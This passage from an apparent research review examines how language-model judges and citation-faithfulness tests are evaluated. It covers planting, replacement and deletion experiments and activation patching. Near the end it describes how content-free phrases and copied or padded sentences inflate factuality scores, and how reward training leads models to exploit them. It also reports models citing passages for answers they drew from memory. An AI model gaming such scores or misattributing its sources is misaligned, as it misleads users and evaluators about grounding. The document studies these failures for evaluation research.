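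| Judge | Single step: errors detected | Single step: false alarms | Whole solution: errors detected | Whole solution: false alarms | Whole solution: exact step found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 89.3% | 54.9% | 57.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 88.4% | 49.3% | 55.8% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 94.2% | 40.4% | 68.0% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 detected the most errors in the single-step task, but it also rejected nearly a third of the correct steps. Its balanced accuracy was about 83%, compared with 86% for GPT-4.1 and 91% for o4-mini.

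False alarms add up over a long explanation. If o4-mini had an independent 10.4% chance of wrongly rejecting each correct step, it would reject at least one step in 76% of flawless 13-step solutions. A score that requires every step to pass would fail most of these solutions, and an even larger share of longer ones. When asked about the whole solution at once, o4-mini raised fewer false alarms than this calculation suggests, but it still reported an error in 40.4% of the flawless solutions.

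These false alarms also inflate the detection rates in the whole-solution task. A judge that finds fault with half of all flawless solutions will also mark many flawed ones as wrong without having located the planted error. Naming the exact step is harder, and GPT-4.1 did so in only 57.6% of cases. When the judges did name a step, it was within two steps of the right one 76% to 81% of the time. On average, the step they named was 0.4 to 1.2 steps too early. Mittal and Arike suggest that judges stop at the first step that looks suspicious. A developer can use such a verdict to find the part of an explanation that needs checking, but not to decide which sentence to delete.

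**Errors in prose.** Mittal and Arike found that the errors o4-mini caught in the single-step task contained far more mathematical notation than the ones it missed. It detected 93% of changed numbers and 95% of changed operators, but only 81% of moderate rewordings, of which there were just 37. When it wrongly accepted a step, it tended to say that the step "directly follows" without checking it. Causal explanations are mostly prose, so judges may well miss more errors in them than in mathematics.

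All three judges caught 79.8% of the altered steps, and they mostly missed different ones, so Mittal and Arike estimate that several judges together could detect more than 98%. But if a single judge could reject a step, combining them would also produce more false alarms.

To test whether judges notice missing steps, Mittal and Arike deleted 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the steps in the middle part of each solution. At 70%, a 13-step solution loses six steps. The judges then rated the completeness of the remaining reasoning from 0 to 4.

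| Middle steps deleted | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini | Reference score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.82 | 3.90 | 3.75 | 3.47 |
| 30% | 3.74 | 3.86 | 3.63 | 3.06 |
| 50% | 3.39 | 3.67 | 3.26 | 2.44 |
| 70% | 2.95 | 3.29 | 2.91 | 2.17 |

Even with 70% of the middle steps removed, 57% to 75% of the judges' ratings were 3 or 4. The judges also had trouble telling which solutions had the worst gaps. At 70% removal, the rank correlation between their ratings and the reference scores was 0.15 to 0.33.

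To produce the reference scores, GPT-4.1 was given the original solution and the deleted steps. It was also one of the three judges. Mittal and Arike point out that o4-mini's average ratings were closer to the reference than GPT-4.1's own. This is evidence against strong favouritism, but it doesn't show that the reference scores are right. The steps were deleted at random, so some may have been steps that any competent reader could fill in, and a rating of 3 would then be reasonable. Human ratings of the shortened solutions would show how lenient the judges were.

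In *C2-Faith*, "causality" means that one step follows logically from another. For example, 2x = 6 implies that x = 3 but does not cause it. A judge can check a step of algebra against the steps before it, but checking "coffee lowers inflammation" requires evidence from outside the explanation. The planted errors are also unusual because the later steps still continue from the original, correct step. A judge that sees the whole solution can use this mismatch as an extra clue, which would be missing if a model had made the error itself and carried it forward.

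The percentages may therefore be too high or too low for causal explanations. The three judges also date from 2025, and each task used a single prompt, so newer models or better prompts might reduce the errors. The experiment does show that a judge can be good at checking single steps but poor at noticing missing ones.

### Agreement with people on causal criteria

Other studies report that judges agree well with people about causal explanations. In *The Illusion of What If*, PRISM's link scores correlated at 0.81 with human scores, compared with 0.92 between people. Replacing GPT-5.4 with Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge did not change the ranking of the six models tested. People who audited the extracted links considered 89% to 92% of them valid, so a response can occasionally lose credit for a link it never stated. These results are good evidence that PRISM measures how clearly a response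 expresses its causal links, but they don't show that the links are true or that a source supports them.

*From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (Porbeck, Adriano and Giese, 2026) studied explanations of software bugs. Twelve people with a background in software engineering read 24 explanations, three for each of eight bugs, along with a short description of the real cause. They passed or failed each explanation on several criteria, including whether it gave a coherent causal chain from the fault to the failure. Three language models then graded the same explanations 12 times each.

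| Criterion | Judges' agreement with individual human labels | Explanations that people passed |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies the problem | 82% to 90% | 91% |
| Gives a clear causal chain | 71% to 77% | 78% |
| Suggests what to do next | 85% to 90% | 90% |

Porbeck and colleagues conclude that the models can reliably replace people on these criteria. But a program that passed every explanation would have agreed with people 91%, 78% and 90% of the time, at least as often as any of the judges. Grok-4.1-fast did pass every explanation on the last criterion, which gave it the highest agreement of the three judges.

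The published figures also imply that every explanation got a pass from at least half of the people on each of these criteria, because the overall pass rate equals the average size of the majority, which is possible only if the majority never voted "fail". The sample therefore contained no explanation whose causal chain most people considered broken, so it can't show whether the judges would have caught one. The results don't show that the judges were bad either, because people disagreed so much about the causal chains that a judge that gave each explanation a single verdict could have matched at most 78% of their labels. A better test would include explanations that experts had rejected.

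The same study also tested whether high-scoring explanations are more useful. Models tried to repair 12 bugs using explanations based on different combinations of code, tests and error messages. In the largest set of attempts with DeepSeek-V3.2, 89% of the repairs passed the relevant test when the explanation scored in the top quarter, compared with 34% for the bottom quarter and 50% without any explanation. The score combined all six of the study's criteria, including readability and brevity, but Porbeck and colleagues found that the causal and practical criteria carried the strongest signal.

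The difference is large, but the explanations may not have caused it. Easy bugs are simpler both to explain and to repair, which would produce the same pattern even if the explanations had no effect. Comparing good and bad explanations of the same bug would control for difficulty.

Koupaee and colleagues also checked their judge, GPT-4, against human annotators, who answered the question about each causal link in explanations of ten news articles. People and GPT-4 both rated the researchers' own system above a simpler one. On chain causality, it won 37% of the human comparisons and lost 27%, while under GPT-4 it won 42% and lost 21%. The GPT-4 figures are the same as those for the full test set of 80 articles, so they appear to cover all 80 rather than only the ten that people judged. The comparison supports the ranking of the two systems but doesn't show how often GPT-4 and people agreed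 about individual links.

### Associations reported as causes

None of these comparisons measures how often a judge accepts an answer that reports an association as a cause. The planted errors in *C2-Faith* are mathematical, and the bug explanations concern failures with a known cause. The scale in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* covers this error, but the accuracy of its grades depends on how well the judge can notice it.

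The nearest evidence comes from Koupaee and colleagues, who tested how well models identify causes. They used CRAB, a dataset of about 2,700 pairs of events from news articles, each scored for how strongly one event caused the other. They treated pairs with a score above 50 as causal. The non-causal pairs consisted of the remaining pairs, whose events belong to the same story but have no strong causal link, and the causal pairs in reverse order. A model that confuses association with cause, or gets the direction wrong, will make mistakes on these pairs.

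When GPT-4o judged each pair separately, its balanced accuracy was 74%. Koupaee and colleagues then gave four copies of the model different instructions:

- look at which event came first;
- look for people or things that take part in both events;
- ask whether the second event would have happened without the first;
- consider background knowledge that the article leaves out.

The copies discussed their answers for up to three rounds, and another copy made the final decision. This raised balanced accuracy to 77% and the total cost from $4 to about $30. Removing any one of the four copies lowered balanced accuracy to between 74% and 75%. Combining the instructions helped by only three points, even though they correspond closely to the errors in the coffee example.

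Some of the remaining errors may be in the labels. One article reports that customers of Silicon Valley Bank rushed to withdraw their money and that the bank failed because it could not cope. Three copies of the model concluded that the withdrawals caused the collapse. The fourth, which relied on background knowledge instead of the article's account, concluded the reverse, because customers usually panic when a bank collapses. The dataset's label matches the fourth copy's answer, and Koupaee and colleagues describe the case as a correct expert failing to persuade the others, but the article supports the other three.

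The same confusion appears in model-written explanations. In one chain from Koupaee and colleagues' system, a suicide bombing at a market kills people, and the next event is that the victims were mainly shopkeepers and labourers. The last statement describes the victims rather than an effect of their deaths. The researchers classify the chain as mixing correlation with causation.

A direct test of judges would keep the passage fixed and change only the strength of the claim. Given the coffee passage, a judge should accept "coffee drinkers had less liver disease" and reject "coffee reduced liver disease". The test would also need passages about randomised trials, in which the stronger claim is correct. Otherwise, a judge could get a perfect score by rejecting every claim that contains a causal verb.

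### Checking causes against an event log

When a system's records show which events are connected, a program can check a causal answer without a language model as judge. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) does this for agents that search a company's records. The company is simulated, with 72 people and 22,530 events over 60 days, spread across systems such as Slack, Jira and email. The simulation's designer declares in advance which types of event cause which others. Two events count as cause and effect if their types match a declared pair, they occur in the right order within a time limit, and they share an identifier such as a ticket number.

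A typical question asks whether staff would have written an incident report sooner if they had resolved the problem earlier. The agent states whether the outcome would have changed, names the mechanism, and gives the identifiers of the cause and the effect. A program checks these fields, the causal direction and the people involved against the log. The answer counts as correct only if its combined score is at least 0.80. A separate score, with equal weight, covers the agent's search, including whether it retrieved evidence for both events.

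In one case, the agent DeepSeek-V4-Pro had to decide whether staff would have written a summary of a contact with GitHub if three colleagues had not opened an incident that day. According to the log, they would not have, because the incident created the need for outside coordination. The agent opened the incident ticket, which listed a Slack thread connecting the two events, but never opened the thread. It decided that the events were unrelated because they concerned different technical topics, and its answer scored 0.062. Flynt describes the reasoning as internally coherent, so a score based only on the answer's own logic could have been high.

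Across 27 causal questions, the agent's average answer score was 0.063 when it could search the records and 0.220 when it saw only the question. Flynt attributes the higher score largely to patterns in the wording of the questions. Another reason may be that the program builds the questions from causal links that exist in the log. An agent that always assumes a link will often be partly right, while one that searches badly and finds no link will be wrong. The questions therefore mainly test whether an agent can find a real cause, and much less whether it invents one.

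*GroundEval* also compares its scoring with that of language-model judges, though not on a causal question. An agent had to find out whether a certain page existed in the company's records. It answered that the page did not exist, without having opened it, and its answer score was 0. The judges, Kimi-K2.6 and ChatGPT-5.5, rated the response 0.90 and 0.85. Both were given only the question and the response, so they could not detect the error. The case doesn't show that a judge with access to the log would have made the same mistake.

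A log can settle causal questions in this simulation because the designer's rules define what counts as a cause. In a real company, a shared ticket number shows only that two events are associated. For example, a customer's complaint might lead staff both to open an incident and to call a supplier, and they might record both under the same ticket. If the rules listed incidents as a cause of supplier calls, the program would accept "the incident led to the call", even though the complaint caused both.

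## Experiments that change the source to see whether the answer changes

To find out whether a model used the source it cites, researchers change the source and run the model again. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the document both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. If a citation is faithful, altering the relevant information in the document should make the model either change its statement or reach it another way, for example from memory. Adding irrelevant text elsewhere should not move the citation, as long as the answer stays the same.

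In the museum example, the model wrote "The museum opened in 1987" and cited passage A, the only passage with the year. Passage C was about the walk from the station. A researcher could edit these passages in several ways:

- **Planting.** The researcher copies a few words of the answer, such as "museum opened in 1987", to the end of passage C and asks the question again. Passage A stays in place. The researcher then checks whether the citation has moved to C.
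- **Replacement.** The researcher changes 1987 to 1983 in every passage and asks again. A model that now answers 1983 has followed the passages, and one that still answers 1987 has relied on memory.
- **Deletion.** The researcher removes passage A, then either asks again or measures how much less probable the original answer has become.

A result after an edit means little until one knows how often the same result occurs without the edit. The control-subtracted rate takes this into account:

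control-subtracted rate = share of cases with the result after the edit − share of cases with the result without the edit

*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) calls this the "attributable rate", although it is unrelated to the share of claims that have support.

### Planting words in another passage

Wallat and colleagues ran the first planting experiment on Command R+, a Cohere model trained to answer with citations. They gave it real user questions from the Natural Questions dataset, with five Wikipedia passages for each. They took a short phrase that the model had cited, usually two to four tokens long, and appended it to another document. The model cited that document for the phrase in 12% of cases when the document was chosen at random, 57% when the model had considered it relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something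 else. They concluded that post-rationalization, attaching a citation to an answer the model already had, is common.

Khan and Bhuyan repeated the experiment with a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control. The model had to end every sentence with exactly one citation. From each cited sentence, they took the four consecutive words with the most characters and appended them to another passage. They then ran the model again, found the sentence in the new answer that best matched the original, and checked its citation.

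In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon's summary, although the article about Ledger was still in its input.

The table shows their results on Natural Questions. A "hit" is a citation of the passage with the planted words.

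| Passage that received the words | What counts as a hit | Hits with planting | Hits without planting | Control-subtracted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved but not cited | The original claim cites it | 52 of 371 | 0 of 371 | 14.0 points |
| Taken from another question | The original claim cites it | 40 of 371 | 0 of 371 | 10.8 points |
| Cited for another sentence | Any sentence cites it | 58 of 69 | 69 of 69 | −15.9 points |
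| Cited for another sentence | The original claim cites it | 9 of 69 | 0 of 69 | 13.0 points |

The control in the first row is zero by design. Removing the four words restores the original input, and the model always picks the most probable next token, so it repeats its original answer, which did not cite the passage for this claim.

The third row shows why a control is necessary. Khan and Bhuyan selected passages that the answer already cited for another sentence, so all 69 answers cited them even without any planting. The raw rate of 58 out of 69, or 84%, therefore doesn't show widespread post-rationalization. Counting only citations attached to the original claim gives 9 out of 69, which is close to the rate in the first row.

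Wallat and colleagues looked for citations of the planted phrase itself, so their 55% need not be an artefact of this kind. Still, their 57% is four times the 14% that Khan and Bhuyan found for a similar edit. The two studies used different models and different rules. In Wallat and colleagues' examples a phrase can have several citations, so Command R+ could cite both the altered document and the original, whereas Qwen could cite only one of them. Wallat and colleagues also counted only answers in which the phrase reappeared, while Khan and Bhuyan counted every claim. The rate also depends on the dataset. For the same edit, Qwen's rate was 14.8% on HAGRID but only 2.9% on RAGTruth, which has longer answers and passages from the web instead of Wikipedia.

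Khan and Bhuyan also tested Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct answers. On Natural Questions, the agents' rates were 12.8%, 14.1% and 14.7%, compared with 14.0% for the original model. Across four datasets, one of the twelve comparisons with the original model found a significant difference. In that comparison, R-Search did worse on RAGTruth, with a rate 3.0 points higher.

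The study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7 points. On Natural Questions, an improvement of that size would halve the rate, so the study could easily have missed a reduction by a third. The agents also had to answer from five fixed passages, although they had learned to run their own searches, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit when they search for themselves.

### What a moved citation shows

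A planting experiment tests how a model selects citations, and is only indirect evidence of where the answer came from. In the Joker example, the citation moved because the model's choice of citation responds to matching words. The model could still have read the name in the Ledger article, written its answer from that, and then chosen a citation by looking for similar wording. Conversely, a model that answers from memory may keep citing the article, because the article matches the answer better than a cartoon summary with four extra words.

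Khan and Bhuyan raise another objection themselves. The altered passage does contain the planted words of the claim, so citing it could count as following the prompt's instruction to answer from the passages. They have not checked a sample of cases by hand to see how often this interpretation fits. It fits better when the planted words contain more of the claim. For example, "museum opened in 1987" contains the whole claim, and a reader who opened passage C would find it there, whereas "Heath Ledger plays the" doesn't name a role.

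The position of the planted words could also matter, since Khan and Bhuyan always put them at the end of the passage. Appending four unrelated words would be a useful second control. Wallat and colleagues point out that their test assumes the added text does not change which parts of the input the model uses, and that checking this assumption would require looking inside the model.

Citations also depend on information unrelated to a passage's content. Abolghasemi (2026), in *Evaluation of bias and robustness in search and conversational systems*, told models whether a human or a language model had written each document, and sometimes swapped the labels. In one test on Natural Questions, Llama 3 received one relevant document and several irrelevant ones. When the relevant document was labeled "human" and the others "LLM", 59.9% of the model's citations were correct. With the labels swapped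 and the text unchanged, 44.8% were correct. The share of correct answers fell much less, from 79.0% to 76.2%. Across models and settings, author labels changed citation quality by 3% to 18%.

### Looking inside the model

Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, examined how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct decides whether to add a citation. They ran each question twice, once with a relevant document, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and once with an irrelevant one. With the relevant document the model tended to follow its answer with a citation, and with the irrelevant document it tended to end the sentence. They then used activation patching, which copies the values of one internal component from one run into the other, and measured how far the model's preference for a citation shifted:

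patching score = (preference after patching − preference with irrelevant document) / (preference with relevant document − preference with irrelevant document)

Suppose the preference is 4 with the relevant document, −2 with the irrelevant one and 1 after patching. The score is 3/6, so patching the component restores half of the difference.

Many components contribute to citation, and none controls it alone. Disrupting one can remove a citation far more easily than restoring one can produce it. In an important early step, the model matches names between the document and the question. Copying the values at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citation, even though the question was worded identically in both runs. Van Dort and Heuss report that the values at the answer itself were not among the most decisive, which is surprising if the model cites a document because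 it took the answer from there.

Strengthening the components involved in citing by 20% produced more than 90% of the missing citations and hardly affected the answers, so the model can evidently add a citation without changing its answer. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that citing can be a separate process that runs in parallel with answering and relies on shallow cues. However, they did not map the components that produce the answer, so the two processes may still overlap. They also located the citing components in only one model, using short questions with a single document each.

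This account fits the planting results, since copied words would easily mislead a model that cites by matching names. It also strengthens the objection to treating those results as evidence of memory, because if citing and answering are separate, the citation can change while the answer still comes from the original source.

### Replacing a fact with a false one

A replacement experiment changes a fact in the source and checks whether the answer, rather than the citation, changes. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) looked for a number, often a year, that appeared in both a model's answer and the retrieved passages. They replaced it with a false number throughout the passages and asked the question again. They classified the claim as coming from memory if the model repeated the original number, and from the passages if it gave the false one.

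memory rate = claims that keep the original number / (claims that keep it + claims that adopt the false number)

They discarded answers that contained neither number. They also excluded questions that contained the original number, because the model could have read it there.

For example, they asked who plays Snowman in *Smokey and the Bandit* and changed the film's date in the passages to 1952. Qwen2.5-7B named the actor and cited three of the passages, but gave the film's correct date, 1977. The same model did depend on the source when they changed the date of the first iPhone to 1967. It answered, absurdly, that Apple had released the phone on June 29, 1967.

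The table gives the results for 800 questions from ASQA, a dataset of factual questions with long answers. The last column shows how many of the claims from memory had a citation anyway.

| Model | Claims from memory | Memory rate | Claims from memory with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6 of 498 | 1.2% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27 of 417 | 6.5% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38 of 456 | 8.3% | 95% |
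| Qwen2.5-7B | 35 of 426 | 8.2% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56 of 420 | 13.3% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70 of 446 | 15.7% | 94% |

The four larger models cited passages about as often for claims from memory as for claims from the passages, so a reader could not tell the two apart by looking for missing citations. The rate rose with size among the Qwen models, but Llama-3.1-8B had a higher rate than a Qwen model almost twice its size. Adding four example answers to the prompt raised the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 5.4% to 12.6%. These figures apply only to claims with a suitable number. About 70% of the ASQA answers had one, compared with 16.5% of answers in ELI5, a dataset that asks for longer explanations.

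Abbas and colleagues' first results were much higher because their program changed the text of each passage but not its title. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" might then give the year as 2029 in the text, and a model that answered 2016 could have read it in the title. The program classified such answers as coming from memory. A blind check of these early labels disagreed with the program in 18 of 97 cases. The unedited titles caused 15 of these disagreements.

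Correcting the mistake lowered the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2% on ASQA and from 16.2% to 2.4% on QAMPARI, a dataset of questions that each have many answers. The uncorrected rates were all between 12% and 22%, which the researchers first took for a stable finding. Similar results on several datasets can therefore come from the same mistake. To avoid this one, an edit has to change the original fact everywhere the model could find it.

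**How false the new number is.** Models rejected a false date more often when it was further from the truth.

| Distance of the false date from the true one | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years (the default) | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

A model that reasonably rejects a nineteenth-century date for the iPhone may still have relied on the passages for its original answer. Abbas and colleagues therefore describe the rate as resistance to contradicting evidence. They consider the smallest distance the best approximation to a test of where the answer came from. The range from 1.2% to 15.7% comes from the default distance, so it probably includes some claims that the models would have taken from the passages if the false date had been more plausible.

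**Objections to the edited source.** Qwen2.5-14B's answers often gave the false number along with an objection to it. When asked when the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, the model gave 2029, the year in the edited passages, and added that the dates seemed unusually high and might be an error. Its answers included both the true and false numbers and an objection to the source in 140 cases, about a quarter of its records, compared with one case for Qwen2.5-7B. Impossible dates don't explain all the larger model's objections, since they still appeared in 43 cases when the false date was within five years of the true one.

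Abbas and colleagues count these 140 answers as coming from the passages because they report the false number, which gives Qwen2.5-14B a memory rate of 13.3%. Leaving them out would raise the rate to 20.0%, and counting them as memory would raise it to 47%. The choice is debatable. Three people labelled 120 of this model's answers without seeing the automatic labels, and their majority label differed from the automatic one in 20 cases. In 15 of these, the model had followed the passage while objecting to it, and the majority classified the answer as coming from memory.

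Abbas and colleagues tested no model larger than 14 billion parameters. Frontier models probably recall more facts and detect more edits, which would make the results harder to interpret.

Scoring support with an NLI model did not reveal which claims came from memory. When the NLI model scored each claim against the passage that supported it best, its AUROC was between 0.45 and 0.55 for the six models, about the same as guessing. Abbas and colleagues argue that this is inherent to the problem, because a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with what it has written. Their argument is correct for ordinary answers. If the passage gives 1987 and the model recalls 1987, even a perfect judge of support would accept the claim.

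But the experiment doesn't create this situation, because the original number no longer appears in the edited passages. A claim from memory therefore contradicts the passage it cites, and a good judge of support should reject it. With only the cited passage as input, the NLI model still had an AUROC of just 0.53. It gave claims from memory a higher average probability of entailment than claims from the passages (0.33 against 0.21). The NLI model failed to detect changed numbers, so its failure is not evidence that a better judge would also fail.

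### Deleting a passage

Deletion seems the most direct way to find out whether a source mattered. Researchers usually measure it by the probability that the model gives to its original answer, written p below:

necessity of a passage = log p(answer, given all passages) − log p(answer, given all passages except this one)

sufficiency of a passage = log p(answer, given this passage alone) − log p(answer, given all passages)

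A high necessity score means the answer becomes much less probable without the passage. A sufficiency score near zero means the passage alone makes the answer about as probable as all the passages do together. SelfCite, a training method that Abbas and colleagues include in their comparison, rewards models for citing passages that score well on both measures.

The table uses invented probabilities for the answer "1987" to show what these scores can miss.

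| Where the model can find the year | All passages | All except A | A alone | No passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage A only | 95% | 5% | 95% | 5% |
| Passage A and a duplicate | 95% | 94% | 95% | 5% |
| Passage A and its memory | 95% | 90% | 95% | 90% |

In the first row, deletion correctly identifies passage A as the source. Deleting A has almost no effect in the other two rows, because the model can still get the answer from the duplicate in the second row and from memory in the third. Passage A still looks sufficient in the third row, but so would the passage about the station, because the model gives the answer a probability of 90% without any passages. A sufficiency score therefore needs to be compared with a no-passage baseline.

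*ContextCite* (2024) deletes many random selections of sentences instead of one passage at a time. In one example, it ran the model on 32 such selections from a text of 98 sentences. It then fits a formula that predicts the probability of the original answer from the sentences that remain:

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁ × (1 if sentence 1 remains, otherwise 0) + w₂ × (1 if sentence 2 remains, otherwise 0) + …

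The left side, called the logit, can take any value, so it is easier to predict with a sum than a probability is. Each sentence's weight w is its score. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), which uses the same procedure, explains how it can work with fewer runs than sentences. A model often relies on only a few of its sources, so the weights are fitted with LASSO, a method that favours formulas in which most weights are zero.

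Random deletion can help with duplicates, since some runs remove both copies, but no run removes the model's memory. Abbas and colleagues tested whether such methods could distinguish claims that came from memory from claims that came from the passages. On Qwen2.5-7B's claims, *ContextCite* had an AUROC of 0.51, and deleting one passage at a time had 0.54. Across all six models, deleting one passage at a time scored between 0.54 and 0.67. These results don't show that either method fails to find passages that influence an answer, which is what both are meant to do.

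Deleting a source and replacing it can give opposite results for the same claim. For 220 of the claims that Abbas and colleagues tested, Qwen2.5-7B could state the original number without any passages, so deleting the passages would leave the number in place. But when the passages gave a false number, the model adopted it in 191 of those 220 cases. Deletion is the right test of whether the user would have received the same fact without the source, and replacement is the right test of whether an error in the source would reach the user.

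The effect of deleting a passage is harder to interpret when a model searches repeatedly. In one example from *Bridge Evidence*, an agent had to find the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. It first read a passage that named the governor, Linda Lingle, but not her party. Without that passage, it would not have had her name to search for. But deleting a later passage about her party would not change the answer if the agent had already read the same fact elsewhere.

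In that study, deleting a document had a median effect of zero on the answer, the next search and the number of turns. For about 37% of the documents, the agent did worse overall when the document was deleted, but its final answers were on average slightly better after a deletion. Some of the losses may therefore have occurred because any change to the input can alter the steps an agent takes afterward. Deleting documents unrelated to the question would control for this.

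### Comparing predictions with and without the passages

A related approach keeps the answer fixed and compares the probabilities the model gives to the answer's words with and without the passages. Abbas and colleagues found that this worked best for the disputed number alone, with an average AUROC of 0.79. Averaging over the whole sentence lowered the AUROC to between 0.67 and 0.70, because most words in a sentence provide no information about where the number came from.

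Even the better signal measures what the model knew rather than what it used. Among the 220 claims whose number Qwen2.5-7B could state without passages, the AUROC fell to 0.65. Most warnings to users based on the signal would also have been false alarms, because at most 45% of the flagged claims came from memory, whatever share of claims Abbas and colleagues flagged.

*Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar comparison to generate citations. The method finds the words in an answer whose predictions change most when the passages are present. It then measures how sensitive each of these words is to every word in the passages, and cites the passages with the strongest influence. On 1,144 short answers in five languages, the citations matched human labels 79.0% or 83.4% of the time, depending on a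 cut-off, without tuning on labelled examples. An NLI model with machine translation reached 84.2%.

That agreement doesn't show that the method measures whether an answer depends on its sources. The people judged whether each document supported the answer, so a method could match their judgments perfectly by finding supporting documents that the model never used.

### Testing the tests

Tests of source dependence are hard to validate because nobody knows what a model used to produce an ordinary answer. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) get around a similar problem by creating cases in which they know the reason for the answer. They study models' explanations of their answers, not citations.

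They edit what a model treats as fact, either by changing its internal values or by adding the new fact to its prompt. For example, they make one version of a model treat Berlin as the capital of France and another treat London as the capital. Asked whether Paris is the capital of France, both versions should answer "no". The explanation "because Berlin is the capital of France" is faithful for the first version and unfaithful for the second. The researchers then give a faithfulness metric one version of the model and both explanations:

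diagnosticity = number of pairs in which the faithful explanation gets the higher score / number of pairs

A metric that assigns random numbers would score about 0.5. Several metrics in the study alter a model's written reasoning, much as the citation experiments alter its sources. "Early Answering" cuts the reasoning short, "Adding Mistakes" inserts errors, and "Filler Tokens" replaces all of it with dots. If the model's prediction then changes a lot, the metric counts the reasoning as faithful.

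Zaman and Srivastava found that results varied across tasks and models. Filler Tokens did best overall. Metrics with a continuous score were generally better than yes-or-no metrics, but could be sensitive to noise and to the choice of model. Part of the difference arises because the diagnosticity formula counts ties as failures. If a yes-or-no metric scores both explanations the same in 80 of 100 pairs and is right in 15 of the other 20, its diagnosticity is only 0.15, although it is right in three-quarters of the pairs it separates. Planting and replacement experiments could have a similar problem, because they usually record only whether the citation or the number changed.

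The test also depends on whether the edits work. If a model still treats Paris as the capital after the edit, neither explanation is faithful, and the test can penalize a metric for missing a difference that doesn't exist. To check the edits, Zaman and Srivastava measured whether the edited model assigned a higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation than to the other one.

A researcher could test citation experiments similarly by writing passages about museums that don't exist, so that a model could give the correct opening years only by reading them. If its citations still moved after planting as often as they do for well-known facts, the movement could not be a sign that the model had answered from memory.

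## Experiments that raise the score without better grounding

An attributability score can rise without better grounding if someone edits an answer to suit the judge, or if a developer trains a model with the score as its reward and the model learns to write whatever the judge accepts. Editing experiments reveal weaknesses in a score, and training experiments show which ones a model will learn to exploit on its own.

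### Adding text without content

Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested whether empty phrases raise the scores of summaries. They looked for word pairs that were unusually common in the summaries each metric rated highest, and built the phrase "the document discusses" from them. They also wrote the sentence "The summary entails information in the document" to assert that the summary was accurate. They scored each addition alone and then at the end of real summaries.

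The phrases strongly affected four metrics: SummaC-Conv, which uses an NLI model, and three trained checkers, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck. When the phrases replaced a summary entirely, they scored on average more than 0.2 points higher than it did, although one of them, "the document discusses", isn't a complete sentence. Adding them to a summary raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15 points, about as much as correcting a real error did. In one example, which the researchers chose for its large effect, AlignScore's rating of a claim about the PlayStation 4's UK release rose from 0.33 to 0.76 when a vouching sentence was added after it.

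The gains were often larger than the score gap between summaries by models such as GPT-4 and those by much smaller models. A developer could therefore move a weak system up a leaderboard by adding one fixed phrase to its summaries. When GPT-4o-mini was prompted to rate each summary's consistency directly, the phrases barely changed its ratings. But when the source contradicted common knowledge, the model sometimes rated a true summary that the source didn't support above a false one that it did. It rated the unsupported summary higher in about 3% of these cases, compared with 0.2% when the source was accurate.

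Most of the metrics also gave higher scores to faulty summaries after Ramprasad and Wallace had added random sentences from the source. The gain was often as large as the gain from correcting the error. A judge that accepts the added sentence is right to do so, since the source does support it. The original error remains, but it counts for less in the average:

padded rate = (supported claims + added supported claims) / (all claims + added supported claims)

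The museum answer had five sentences, four supported by some retrieved passage. Restating the opening year five more times, with a citation to passage A each time, raises the attributable rate from 4/5 to 9/10, citation recall from 3/5 to 8/10 and citation precision from 3/4 to 8/9. The visitor learns nothing new. The claim about the café still has no source, so a whole-answer score stays at 0. Causal scores that average over links have the same weakness. Adding several obvious links, such as "the museum closes on Mondays, so visitors can't enter on Mondays", raises the score of an answer with one doubtful link.

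Newer judges can recognise padding if they compare whole answers. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) prompted the language model Gemma-4-31B to compare 200 pairs of answers in which one answer had an extra sentence that restated another sentence. They stated in the prompt that repetition adds nothing, and the judge preferred the padded answer 15.5% of the time. It also preferred an intact answer to one with a planted unsupported sentence 99.3% of the time.

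Even an accurate judge can't detect repetition if it checks one sentence at a time. It should also accept a trivial claim if the passages support it. If a question asks who sang a song, "The song was released" is true, and any passage about the song supports it. Pham and colleagues call such a sentence vacuous, meaning that their checker accepts it even when given the question instead of the passages. On ASQA, 21.5% of the supported sentences that Qwen3.5-9B wrote in its own words were vacuous before any training on the score.

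### Why copying raises the reward

Pham and colleagues then trained models with an attributability score as the reward. This reward, R, is the share of an answer's sentences that Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, one of the two leading judges in Godbole and Jia's comparison, classifies as supported by the retrieved passages. A sentence counts as copied if at least half its words belong to runs of five or more words that also occur in the passages, and otherwise as written by the model.

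If p is the share of sentences that are copied, s_c the share of copied sentences with support, and s_a the share of written sentences with support, then:

R = p × s_c + (1 − p) × s_a = s_a + p × (s_c − s_a)

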